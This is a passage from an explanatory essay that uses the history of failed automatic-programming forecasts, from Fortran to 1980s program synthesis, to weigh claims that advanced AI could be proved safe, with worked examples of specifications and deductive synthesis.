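# What failed forecasts of automatic programming say about proving advanced AI safe

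## What is automatic programming, and what does it have to do with proving AI safe?

Automatic programming means having a machine produce a program from a description at a higher level than the programming languages of the day. From the 1950s onward, researchers repeatedly forecast that people would soon only have to state what they wanted and a machine would write the program, often with a mathematical proof that it was correct. Machines now write a great deal of code, but by a different method than researchers forecast and mostly without the proof.

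In a related forecast, some AI safety researchers expect the mathematical guarantees that already exist for some ordinary software to extend to advanced AI systems. One family of proposals for achieving this is called guaranteed safe AI. How much the failed forecasts of automatic programming should count against this one depends on what they have in common, and explaining that requires a few terms from computer science.

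### Programs and specifications

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, without saying how. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, wrote their specifications in one standard form:

f(a) ⇐ find z such that R(a, z), where P(a)

Here a is the input and z is the output. The input condition P defines which inputs the program must handle, and the output condition R defines how the output must relate to the input. For the whole-number square root of n, the input condition is that n is a whole number, zero or larger, and the output condition is that z is a whole number with z² ≤ n < (z+1)². If n is 10, then z must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The specification doesn't give a method for finding z. One program might try 0, 1, 2 and so on, another might repeatedly halve the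 range of candidates, and both would meet the specification.

Sorting is the usual teaching example, and *Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a new specification language, still calls it "the canonical example". To specify a program that puts a list of numbers in increasing order, it is not enough to require that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Manna and Waldinger wrote the two conditions as ordered(z) and perm(l, z), where the second means that the output z is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input list l. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two conditions almost half a century later.

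Even "the same items" has to be defined carefully. If the second condition requires only that every number in either list also occur in the other, then 1, 2 is an acceptable answer for the list 2, 2, 1. Requiring the lists to be equally long is not enough either, because that still allows 1, 1, 2. Each number has to occur equally often in both lists. Boyer and Moore (1973), in *Proving Theorems about LISP Functions*, described a system that automatically proved facts about other programs. They listed four such facts about one sorting program: its output is in order, has the same members as the input, has the same length, and contains each item as many times as the input does. The first and last are together enough to specify sorting, but the first three are not.

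A specification can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write specifications, illustrates this with binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The task is to return the position of the item's first occurrence, or −1 if the item is absent. One faulty specification rejects lists with repeated items, which are valid inputs. Another doesn't allow the answer −1. Two others are too lax, because one accepts unsorted lists and the other accepts any occurrence of the item instead of the first.

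Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measured how common lax specifications are in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes the input and output conditions next to the code and an automatic tool tries to prove that the code meets them. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. In one example, a program computes how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 can be proved to meet the same specification.

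The specification in this example was labelled strong in the collection of test problems it came from. Silva and colleagues showed that, in that collection's single-program files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People made the same mistake less often. In a second collection, labelled by hand, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and 19 of those 20 were for weak specifications labelled strong.

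A weak specification, which leaves some choices open, is not always faulty. For example, a clerk who sorts customer records by surname may not care which of two customers called Smith comes first. A strong specification can still be wrong, as when it demands decreasing order and the user wants increasing order. No proof about the program can show whether the specification matches what its author had in mind.

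### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof is a chain of statements, each following by a fixed rule from earlier ones or from agreed starting points. It can cover inputs that testing leaves out. Ten different numbers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and testing a program on all of them still doesn't establish that it works on lists of eleven.

A short argument by induction shows that the sorting program Boyer and Moore examined works for lists of every length. The program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first item where it belongs. Given an empty list, it returns an empty list, which is in order. If the program works for lists of one length, it also works for lists one item longer, because it sorts everything after the first item correctly and then places the first item just before the first one that is at least as large. So it works for lists of one item,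 then for lists of two, and so on.

Proof search means finding such an argument, which takes far more computation than checking one already found. Rich and Waters (1992) explained in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* that the search grows exponentially, because at every step there are many ways to apply the rules to the facts. If ten moves are open at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, but checking it means looking at only twenty steps. Good rules of thumb can greatly shorten the search on easy problems. Boyer and Moore's system, which picked one line of attack and kept to it, needed about eight seconds per theorem on a 1973 computer.

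A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a proof follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the source of the proof, whether it was a mathematician, a search program or a language model. Silva and colleagues rely on this so that anyone can confirm their verdicts by running Dafny, without trusting the tools that produced them.

Every proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold, including the specification, the checker, the hardware and the assumptions about the environment. In *DafnyCert*, the trusted base includes Dafny itself, another program that guards against tampering and, for the verdicts of weakness, the compiler that turns Dafny code into something a computer can run.

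### Synthesis and verification

In formal verification the program already exists, and the task is to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. In synthesis the machine has to construct the program. The statements to prove look similar:

- Verification: for every a, if P(a), then R(a, f(a)).
- Synthesis: for every a, if P(a), then there is some z such that R(a, z).

The first statement mentions the program f, while the second asserts only that an output meeting the specification exists for every input. Manna and Waldinger required the proof of the second statement to be constructive, meaning that it must show how to find the output. Extracting a program from such a proof is called deductive synthesis.

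A machine that is good at one of these tasks may be no help with the other. Manna and Waldinger observed that the newer provers of the 1970s, including Boyer and Moore's, could handle induction but were "useless for program synthesis", because their designers had given up the ability to prove that something exists. A machine can also combine the two tasks by first writing a program by any means and then proving it correct. When an AI does both for a given formal specification, this is called vericoding. Whichever method is used, a proved program is only as good as its specification, so any of them could legitimately produce the ladder program that always returns 0.

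### A term that kept moving

The phrase "automatic programming" originally referred to sparing programmers the tedious work of writing instructions in a particular machine's numerical code. In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas traced it to a 1940s paper about what people would now call an assembler, a program that turns short mnemonic codes into machine code.

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" covered Fortran, IBM's language for scientific calculation. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus (1958) described the aim as letting people write down the procedure they want in a "natural and concise" way and having a machine carry it out. Fortran let a scientist type something close to an algebraic formula, and a translator of about 25,000 instructions turned it into code for the IBM 704 computer. Backus reported that this cut the cost of programming and removing errors to about a quarter.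 Earlier systems were more modest and, as Backus recalled elsewhere, mostly made up for what the machines of the time lacked, such as built-in arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point.

A Fortran user still had to describe how to get the answer, and no proof came with the result. By the 1970s the ambition had changed. In *Automatic programming*, an encyclopedia entry from that decade, the Soviet computer scientist Ershov described three stages. The first was translating an algorithm into machine code. The second was constructing an algorithm from a compact description of a problem within some fixed class. The third was doing this for problems of any class and also proving the algorithm correct. Parnas was unimpressed. He wrote that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

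Researchers in the field knew the term was hard to define. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, defined the goal as the effective use of computers and immediately conceded that this barely excluded compilers, operating systems or text editors. Rich and Waters called automatic programming "a moving target" and said that by 1992 nobody would apply the name to an assembler or a compiler.

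This makes the old forecasts hard to score. If someone in 1955 had predicted automatic programming within ten years, the prediction would have come true in the 1955 sense in April 1957, when IBM made the Fortran translator available to users of its 704 computer. In Ershov's last sense, it would have failed. An optimist can always count whatever arrived as a success, and a sceptic can stop counting each achievement once it becomes ordinary.

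Forecasts can also come true in part. Rich and Waters described the popular picture of automatic programming as a system that deals directly with the end user, works in every field and needs no human help. They thought this combination was probably unachievable, and noted that every active line of research had given up one of the three. But a fully automatic generator that dealt directly with end users was already feasible in 1992 if its field was narrow enough. Whether a forecast of "programs without programmers" had failed by then depends on whether the forecaster meant every kind of program, which many did not specify.

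Predictions about safety have the same problem, because "provably safe" can refer to anything from one property of one component to the behavior of a whole system in the world. It helps to treat predictions about both automatic programming and safety as assurance forecasts, which predict that a kind of system will come with a specific guarantee by a specific time. A forecast that omits any of these three details is hard to prove wrong, so it deserves little credit if something like it happens.

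### What the two forecasts both assume

Forecasts of programs proved correct and forecasts of provably safe AI share three assumptions. One is that someone can write the right specification. Specifying sorting took several attempts, even though everybody agrees on what a sorted list is. A specification of safe conduct for an AI system has to state which effects on people and their surroundings are acceptable, and there is no comparable agreement about that. Silva and colleagues argue that the problem is becoming more pressing as language models write specifications as well as code.

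Both forecasts also assume that a machine can find the program or the proof. The exponential growth of proof search is an obstacle to this, but better AI would probably help most directly here, because a checker can confirm a proof no matter how the machine found it.

The remaining assumption is that the result holds in use. A proof is about a mathematical object, but the program runs on a physical machine in a particular setting. Boyer and Moore's theory represents numbers as lists that can grow without limit, while a real computer has limited room for them. Rich and Waters gave the example of a program that reads a number written in octal (base eight) and returns its value. Their plain-English description sounds complete, but it doesn't specify what should happen when the value exceeds the largest number the machine can hold, 32,767 in their example. An engineer can find that limit and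 add a line to the specification. For an AI system that acts in the world, the corresponding task is to build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The guarantee fails wherever that description is wrong in a way that matters to the proof.

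## What was promised from the 1950s to the 1980s?

Rich and Waters summed up the popular promise in what they called its "cocktail party" description, in which there would be no more programming. An end user who knew only the field of application, such as accounting, would write a brief statement of what they wanted, and a system that knew only about programming would turn it into an efficient program. The system would deal directly with end users, work equally well in every field, and need no human help.

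Most of the documents in which researchers and companies made their predictions are more careful than this. Some contain dated forecasts, which name an outcome and a year and can be checked when that year arrives. Others contain statements of direction, which describe where programming is heading but not when it will get there, so they deserve little credit even if they come true. Many of the documents are funding proposals, whose writers had a reason to sound hopeful. A proposal should be judged by whether the project met its own milestones with the money it received.

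Old forecasts of every sort are often vaguely worded. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study by the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge their accuracy.

### Fortran and COBOL

In a preliminary specification dated November 10, 1954, IBM (1954) predicted that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and that solving a problem would therefore cost less than half as much. IBM estimated that the cost of an average problem was split roughly equally between analysis, paying people to write and correct the code, machine time for finding errors, and running the finished program. Fortran was supposed to remove the cost of writing and correcting code and of the machine time for finding errors.

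IBM also predicted that a Fortran program would run about as fast as one written by hand. Until then, programmers had to choose between programs that were easy to write and programs that ran fast.

In October 1956, IBM told customers that the FORTRAN system would be available late that year (IBM, 1956). It arrived a few months late, in April 1957. IBM was forecasting the results of work already under way, since *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues) dates the start of the project to the summer of 1954.

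The cost forecast was roughly right. Backus later said that Fortran cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter. Using IBM's breakdown of the dollar, that lowers the total to about 63 cents if "programming" means only coding, or about 44 cents if it includes the analysis. But a quarter of the cost is still far from "virtually eliminate". Backus reported in 1958 that Fortran and similar systems ran at between half and nearly all of the machine's full speed.

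Rich and Waters thought Fortran was arguably a greater advance than anything in the next 35 years. Its promise was modest by later standards and did not include designing algorithms or proving programs correct.

According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay on the history of such predictions, the committee that designed COBOL, a language for business programs, in 1959 and 1960 agreed that more people should be able to program, and chose English-like wording for that reason. Some people hoped that managers would soon read and even write programs. This general aim was half met, since many more people learned to program, though managers don't write COBOL.

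### Herbert Simon's twenty years

The most quoted forecast of the period is by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the original texts of many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960. Others date it to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The shape of automation for men and management*, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

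Muehlhauser thinks the sentence is less extreme in context. Simon was arguing from comparative advantage, the principle that people will keep the jobs in which machines outperform them least. He expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unstructured problems and providing face-to-face services. He did not expect mass unemployment, and in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

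The context softens Simon's economic forecast, because comparative advantage determines who does a job. It does not soften his technical forecast, the famous sentence about what machines would be able to do. Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985, and programming was among the tasks still beyond them.

Simon also wrote about the future of programming, and he had worked on automating it. His Heuristic Compiler of 1961 was apparently the first system with even simple abilities in automatic programming, according to *Herbert A. Simon*, a biographical page on a computing history site. The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes him as saying that the programming occupation was far more likely to "become extinct" than to become "all-powerful", and that computers would increasingly program themselves. Ng cites this as an early example of discouraging people from learning to code.

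The remark is a weak forecast. The quoted passage gives no date, and it only compares two extreme outcomes, so it could be true even if extinction were very unlikely.

Employment figures are mixed. According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, in 2000 the United States had about 700,000 "computer programmers", who write code to somebody else's design, and about as many "software developers", who also work out what to build. By 2019 the number of programmers had fallen to 425,000, as Simon's remark would suggest, but the number of developers had more than doubled, to 1.71 million.

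### Research proposals of the 1970s

Around 1970, the promise began to appear in research proposals. One of them, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, came from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Waldinger worked. It is undated, but it refers to earlier programs that used theorem proving to write other programs, which suggests the end of the 1960s or soon after. The proposal notes that assemblers and compilers had already taken over part of the programmer's job, but people still had to design the algorithms. It says it "seems inevitable" that computers would eventually design algorithms too, and that AI had reached the point where work on the problem "will be fruitful".

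The first of these claims is about direction and has no deadline. Machines do now design algorithms, about half a century later and mostly by another method, but a much longer wait would not have proved a forecast of "eventually" wrong. The second claim is about the near future, so it can be checked, at least loosely.

Manna and Waldinger's *Towards Automatic Program Synthesis* (1970) illustrated their approach with small programs that worked on whole numbers, lists and trees. Their *Knowledge and Reasoning In Program Synthesis* (1975) still described parts of a "projected" system. In *Synthesis* (1979), they described a running system, DEDALUS, with built-in knowledge of subjects such as numbers, lists and sets. A decade of research had produced a working laboratory system, but only for a few mathematical subjects.

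The SRI researchers called the performance of existing synthesis programs unimpressive compared with a person's. They blamed this partly on weak theorem proving, and suspected that theorem proving might be the wrong approach for some programming tasks. They offered their funder better methods and a set of design criteria for a synthesis system. Quoting only "seems inevitable" makes the proposal sound much bolder than it was.

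*Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence and Foundations of Programming* (McCarthy, Binford and colleagues, 1978) listed program synthesis, program verification and knowledge-based programming among the areas that ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, supported at Stanford. ARPA also funded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, began their plans with a list of "Anticipated Milestones". Plans like this should be scored one milestone at a time. They are poor evidence of when their writers expected automatic programming to arrive.

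Some projects in the 1970s had modest goals. Raphael, Fikes and Waldinger described three years of work at SRI in *Research in Advanced Formal Theorem-Proving Techniques* (1973). The goal was to design computer languages for expressing problem-solving procedures, and automatic programming was one of several uses. At MIT, Rich and Shrobe promised a prototype in *Understanding LISP Programs* (1974) that would answer questions about simple programs and find bugs in them. They called the idea a programmer's apprentice, and the MIT project of that name was still running in 1992.

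### The 1980s

In the early 1980s, the promise became a selling point. In 1981, James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, and a small British company released The Last One, a program that generated code from menu choices. Its creator said it would be "the last human-produced program that needs to be written". That forecast failed almost immediately. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* credits the wider movement with database query languages, spreadsheets and report builders, which let people do more without a programmer while demand for programmers kept rising.

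Governments made larger investments. In 1982, the Japanese trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems, with a budget of about ¥57 billion (roughly $320 million), according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. The project aimed to build computers that reasoned in logic and communicated in something close to ordinary language. Such machines would have provided much of what the cocktail party description required.

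The same essay reports that people generally regard the project as a commercial failure, because ordinary computers from companies such as Sun and Intel overtook its specialized machines before the decade ended. That judgment is based on sales and speed, and a full assessment would also compare the project's published technical targets with what its engineers built.

The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant was the American plan that came closest to an assurance forecast. Green, Luckham and colleagues, including Balzer and Rich, described it for the US Air Force in *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (1983). They were concerned with military programs of more than a million instructions, which took over a hundred programmers several years to write and then needed at least a decade of maintenance. They estimated that computer hardware had become about a thousand times more powerful,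 while better languages and management had only doubled programmers' productivity.

They proposed that programmers change a formal specification instead of editing finished code. The machine would then replay the recorded steps that had turned the previous version of the specification into a program, adjusting them where necessary. If each type of step could be proved correct, the program and its proof would be "co-derived", and nobody would need to test the code against the specification.

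The plan covered 15 years:

- In three to five years, there would be separate prototype tools for activities such as writing requirements, developing code, testing and managing the project.
- Within ten years, integrated systems would combine many of these tools, and the development tool would replay earlier work automatically.
- In ten to fifteen years, prototypes would combine all of them.

Green and colleagues deliberately left out two features of the cocktail party description. They did not plan for fully automatic synthesis, because they expected that experts with a machine's help could always work from more abstract specifications than a machine could alone. They also left out specifications in ordinary English, which they considered a separate research problem.

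*An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future* (Chase and Reubenstein, 1992) reviewed the results for the Air Force nine years later. The project had only just finished the stage planned for the first three to five years. Researchers had built prototypes of most of the tools, but the Air Force had not commissioned the ones for testing and documentation. The development tool met its early goals for one class of problems, combinatorial algorithms, which search through many possible combinations. It could replay earlier work only in a limited way, and it had tackled only relatively small problems.

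Chase and Reubenstein wrote that turning a specification into code was "far from automated", so the "astounding" productivity gains might not arrive. They still expected "dramatic" ones. Budget cuts explain part of the shortfall, since they ended the first project management contract early and reduced the scope of the second stage. The cuts do not explain why a person still had to guide the derivation of even small programs.

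The abstract of the 1983 report said the new approach "will dramatically improve productivity". *A knowledge-based approach to software development* (1995) still described the improvement in the future tense, in almost the same words.

| Date | Prediction | Type | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Fortran will more than halve the cost of solving a problem and virtually eliminate coding and debugging | Forecast for a product in development | Release later set for late 1956 | Released April 1957; cost roughly right, elimination wrong |
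| 1960 or 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can | Dated forecast | 1980 or 1985 | Wrong |
| 1960s | Programming is likelier to become extinct than all-powerful | Statement of direction | None | Too vague to score |
| About 1970 | Computers will eventually design algorithms | Statement of direction in a funding proposal | None | Came true about 50 years later, mostly by another method |
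| 1982 | Computers will reason in logic and use near-ordinary language | Government program | About 1992 | Commercial failure |
| 1983 | Prototypes will combine tools for every stage of software development | Funding plan with milestones | 1993 to 1998 | First stage partly met and about four years late; main gains still in the future in 1995 |

### Doubters and famous quotations

The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider did not share this optimism. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he expected a long period in which people and computers would work in partnership. He thought it might last 15 years but added that it could be "10 or 500", a range that almost no outcome could contradict. He also cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Even that date was probably too early. Muehlhauser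 quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's judgment that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before.

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British Science Research Council that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government used his report to end most academic funding for AI. Lighthill was judging results up to that point, so his remark doesn't show whether he could predict later ones.

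Rich and Waters predicted that automatic programming systems would be less like self-cleaning ovens than like vacuum cleaners, which help a great deal but leave the user with plenty of work. Like "seems inevitable", their forecast had no date. They also saw no sign in 1992 that AI could become an expert in every field of application or hold a conversation in ordinary language. That was a fair description of the time, but language models can now hold such conversations, and they have weakened the claim about expertise.

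Famous quotations are a poor sample of what people expected, because people remember spectacular failures better than modest successes. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list that includes Simon's sentence, by design contains only failed predictions. IBM's Fortran primer said that the system was meant to "reduce substantially" the time needed to produce an efficient program. That came true, but few people quote it.

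Some of the best-known quotations may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article, including a reference to Alan Turing as "Ronald".

A survey is better evidence, because the researchers choose whom to ask before anyone knows who will be right. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The question was about intelligence in general, not programming, but only about a quarter of the respondents shared the kind of optimism the period is now remembered for.

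## How was a program supposed to come out of a proof, and why did this stall?

In deductive synthesis, the machine extracts a program from a constructive proof that every permitted input has an acceptable output. The theory is well established, and Deville and Lau (1993) trace it in *Logic Program Synthesis* to the Curry–Howard isomorphism, a one-to-one relationship between constructive proofs that an output exists and programs that compute it. A case distinction in the proof becomes a conditional ("if … then … else") in the program. Induction becomes recursion, in which the program calls itself on a smaller input. A lemma, a smaller result used along the way, becomes a subroutine.

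Turning a finished constructive proof into a program is therefore a mechanical step. Getting a machine to find the proof was much harder.

### QA3 and PROW

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) described QA3, a theorem prover at SRI that could write small programs. QA3 used resolution, a rule that combines two statements. For example, resolution derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". To prove that something existed, QA3 assumed that it did not and applied the rule until it reached a contradiction.

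A contradiction alone doesn't give the answer, so Green attached a slot to the starting assumption to record it. In one example, a robot has to get an object to point d. The prover has three facts: the object starts at b, the robot can push it from b to c, and the robot can push it from c to d. The prover starts by assuming the object never reaches d, with the slot empty. Working backwards from the goal, it puts "push from c to d" in the slot and then adds "push from b to c" in front. When it reaches the contradiction, the slot contains both pushes in the right order, which is a short program for the robot.

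Green could use the same prover for four tasks by changing the question. It could check whether one list was a sorted version of another, or find the sorted version of a given list, acting as a very slow sorting program itself. It could also check that a given program sorted every list, or look for a program that did.

*PROW* (Waldinger and Lee, 1969) instead split the work between a prover, which used only facts about the problem, and a separate translator, which turned the finished proof into Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. A user could get programs in another language by changing only the translator. Waldinger and Lee promised that PROW's programs would contain no logical errors and need no debugging, and Green made a similar promise. Both promises depend on the specification and the rest of the trusted base being right.

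### The larger of two numbers

A program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, has this specification:

larger(a, b) ⇐ find z such that z ≥ a and z ≥ b and (z = a or z = b)

Without the last condition, 1,000 would be an acceptable answer for 3 and 7. The theorem to prove is that such a z exists for every a and b.

The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, then a itself meets all three conditions. Otherwise b is larger, and b meets them. Manna and Waldinger arranged derivations like this in a table of goals and outputs, in which each row means that if the goal is true, the output beside it is an acceptable answer:

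| Row | Goal | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z ≥ a and z ≥ b and (z = a or z = b) | z | The specification |
| 2 | a ≥ b | a | Row 1 with a in place of z, leaving out what is obviously true |
| 3 | b ≥ a | b | Row 1 with b in place of z, leaving out what is obviously true |
| 4 | true | if a ≥ b then a else b | Rows 2 and 3 combined, since at least one of their goals always holds |

The goal in row 4 is simply "true", so nothing remains to prove. Its output uses only operations that a computer can carry out, so it is the finished program:

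larger(a, b) = if a ≥ b then a else b

The test a ≥ b comes from the case split, and the two possible results come from the values the prover substituted for z in rows 2 and 3.

A prover could also stop at the conclusion that the answer is "a or b", which is true but useless. In one of Green's examples, an action takes a robot to either b or c, nobody knows in advance which, and a different second action leads to the goal from each. QA3's first proof gave two possible plans with no way to choose between them. Green then gave the prover a test for the robot's position and a conditional, and made it reject any line with two conflicting answers. This produced a usable plan in which the robot takes the first action, checks where it is and then chooses the second.

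Without further help, QA3 found a program much like the one for the larger number. The new program puts two different numbers in ascending order by swapping them if the larger comes first.

Some proofs by cases don't produce a program a computer can run. Suppose the specification requires an output of 1 if a given computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A correct output always exists, because every program either stops or doesn't. But the program that comes out of this proof is "if it stops then 1 else 0", and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can carry out that test for every program. Manna and Waldinger's system excludes such proofs by rejecting any program that contains a test a computer cannot perform.

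### Quotient and remainder

The next example needs induction. Dividing 17 by 5 gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. For whole numbers i and j, the specification is:

divide(i, j) ⇐ find q and r such that i = q·j + r and 0 ≤ r < j, where i ≥ 0 and j > 0

The proof may assume that the theorem holds for the same j and every number smaller than i. This is the induction hypothesis. There are again two cases.

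If i < j, then j does not fit into i even once, so the quotient is 0 and the remainder is i. Both conditions hold, because i = 0·j + i and 0 ≤ i < j.

If i ≥ j, the proof subtracts j once. The result, i − j, is a permitted input because it is not negative, and it is smaller than i because j is positive. By the induction hypothesis, there are numbers q and r such that i − j = q·j + r and 0 ≤ r < j. Adding j to both sides gives i = (q + 1)·j + r. So the quotient of i is one more than that of i − j, and the remainder is the same.

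The program that comes out of this proof is:

```
divide(i, j) =
    if i < j then (0, i)
    else (q + 1, r), where (q, r) = divide(i − j, j)
```

Every part of it corresponds to a step in the proof:

| Part of the program | Step in the proof |
|---|---|
| if i < j … else | The division into two cases |
| (0, i) | The quotient and remainder in the case i < j |
| divide(i − j, j) | The use of the induction hypothesis for i − j |
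| q + 1 | Adding j to both sides of the equation |
| r | The remainder, which stays the same |

Given 17 and 5, the program calls itself on 12, then 7, then 2. Since 2 is less than 5, the last call returns (0, 2). The earlier calls each add 1 to the quotient, giving (1, 2), (2, 2) and finally (3, 2).

The proof also guarantees that the program stops, because the first number gets smaller with each call and never goes below zero. This requires j to be positive. If j were 0, subtracting it would leave i unchanged and the program would call itself forever. The proof would fail at the same point, because the induction hypothesis covers only numbers smaller than i.

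Manna and Waldinger (1982), in *Special Relations in Program-Synthetic Deduction*, used the quotient as an example. In their table, the goal i < j has the output 0, and the goal j ≤ i has the output quot(i − j, j) + 1. They noted that the full derivation mixes these rows with others. A machine therefore has to find the rows that a reader who already knows how to divide would recognize as relevant.

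### What the systems could derive

At first, QA3 could not find a list-sorting program in a reasonable time, even though Green had done much of the work. He had split the problem in two and supplied a description of a subroutine that inserts one number into a sorted list. He had also named the sorting program, specified its number of inputs, and written the induction hypothesis into the question. Green found a correct proof by hand using the same rules, but QA3 produced the program only after he restated the facts in a different form.

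Several of QA3's users also changed its search strategy to suit their problems. Green estimated that adding and debugging a new rule of thumb took from a few minutes to several days, and about a day on average. QA3 was automatic in the sense that it ran by itself once somebody had prepared the problem. That preparation could take longer than writing the program by hand, since a sorting program, for example, is one line of Lisp.

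These systems were particularly weak at induction. In *Toward automatic program synthesis* (1971), Manna and Waldinger emphasized that a program with loops or recursion can only come from a proof by induction. Nearly every program worth deriving has loops or recursion, but resolution provers had no convenient way to represent induction. They broke every statement into simple "or" statements called clauses, which could split an induction hypothesis across several clauses. This made it hard for the prover to detect when the hypothesis applied.

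DEDALUS, Manna and Waldinger's system of the late 1970s, turned a specification into a program by rewriting it step by step, instead of first proving a theorem. The system had over a hundred rules, each itself a small program. Many contained facts about numbers, lists or sets, others described the specification language and Lisp, and a few expressed general principles of programming. One of these principles introduced recursion whenever work on a problem led to a smaller version of the same problem. In the division example, this happens when dividing i by j leads to dividing i − j by j. DEDALUS also made sure that the new program would eventually stop.

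Manna and Waldinger illustrated these methods with programs for processing lists, calculating with numbers and working on arrays, which are tables of stored values. The specifications could use a rich mathematical vocabulary, but the programs were small. People supplied most of their guidance beforehand, as rules built into the system. Manna and Waldinger had argued in 1975 that a synthesis system would need a good deal of knowledge about the subject matter of its programs, which suggests that every new subject would require more rules.

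Manna and Waldinger's 1980 framework returned to proofs. It combined resolution, rewriting and induction in a single system, and it worked on whole statements instead of breaking them into clauses. In the 1978 version they wrote that "no implementation exists", and they left aside the question of how a machine should choose its next step. Their most ambitious example was unification, a method for finding substitutions that make two expressions identical, which QA3 and other resolution provers depend on. They derived the algorithm by hand in *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (1981), as a nontrivial example to show the full power of their approach.

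This is good evidence that the logic was strong enough to produce real algorithms, but very weak evidence that a machine could have found them, because two experts made every choice.

### The growth of the search

If a proof takes twenty steps and each step allows ten possible moves, there are 10²⁰ candidate derivations. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

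Faster computers help little. With ten possible moves at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. A better way of choosing which moves to try helps far more. If a prover could narrow the ten moves to two at every step, it would have only about a million candidates to try for a twenty-step proof.

This kind of judgment was possible on small problems. In one puzzle, a monkey has to push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. QA3 solved this with a proof of about twenty lines and generated only 28 statements along the way. But it had only a few facts to work with, and most of them were relevant. In larger problems, Green found that the prover used facts for purposes they did not suit, which produced useless statements to search through.

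Manna and Waldinger pointed out that program synthesis does not usually require deep mathematics. Each step in the division proof is simple enough for a schoolchild. Synthesis is hard because many other steps are also legal and equally easy, but few of them help complete the proof.

In *On the Use of Inductive Reasoning in Program Synthesis*, Flener and Popelínský reviewed later research that used logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements. They considered it a very positive result that these methods could in principle derive almost any algorithm. But the search spaces were exponentially large, so nobody could run the systems automatically, and researchers recommended letting a person guide the search. Flener and Popelínský objected that the person almost had to know the final algorithm already to speed up the search much, which defeats the purpose of a system meant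 to find it.

### The missing stronger statement

Counting ten moves per step is optimistic for proofs by induction, because induction sometimes fails on a true statement and works only on a stronger one that nobody has supplied.

Adding up odd numbers gives a simple example. The sums 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are 1, 4 and 9, which are all square numbers. To show that this always happens, a prover assumes that the sum of the first n odd numbers is a square, say k², and adds the next odd number, 2n + 1. The result is k² + 2n + 1, and the proof gets stuck because nothing in the assumption shows that this is a square.

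If the prover instead tries to show that the sum of the first n odd numbers is exactly n², the proof takes one line, because adding 2n + 1 to n² gives (n + 1)². The stronger statement is easier to prove because it also gives the prover a stronger hypothesis.

A machine can't find the stronger statement by working through a short list of legal moves, because it could try infinitely many statements. DEDALUS's designers knew about this problem and described a rule that replaced the specification with a more general one that was easier to solve. Choosing the right generalization still takes insight or a great deal of searching.

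Inventing subroutines is difficult for the same reason. The sorting program was easy to write given the idea of inserting one number into a sorted list, but Green supplied that idea himself. He listed inventing such subproblems automatically as a topic for further research, along with choosing induction hypotheses automatically.

### Fast and slow programs

Even a correct proof can give a program that nobody would want to use. The division program above subtracts j again and again, so dividing a billion by 1 takes a billion recursive calls. A different proof of the same theorem gives a much faster program:

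```
divide(i, j) =
    if i < j then (0, i)
    else let (q, r) = divide(i, 2j)
         if r < j then (2q, r)
         else (2q + 1, r − j)
```

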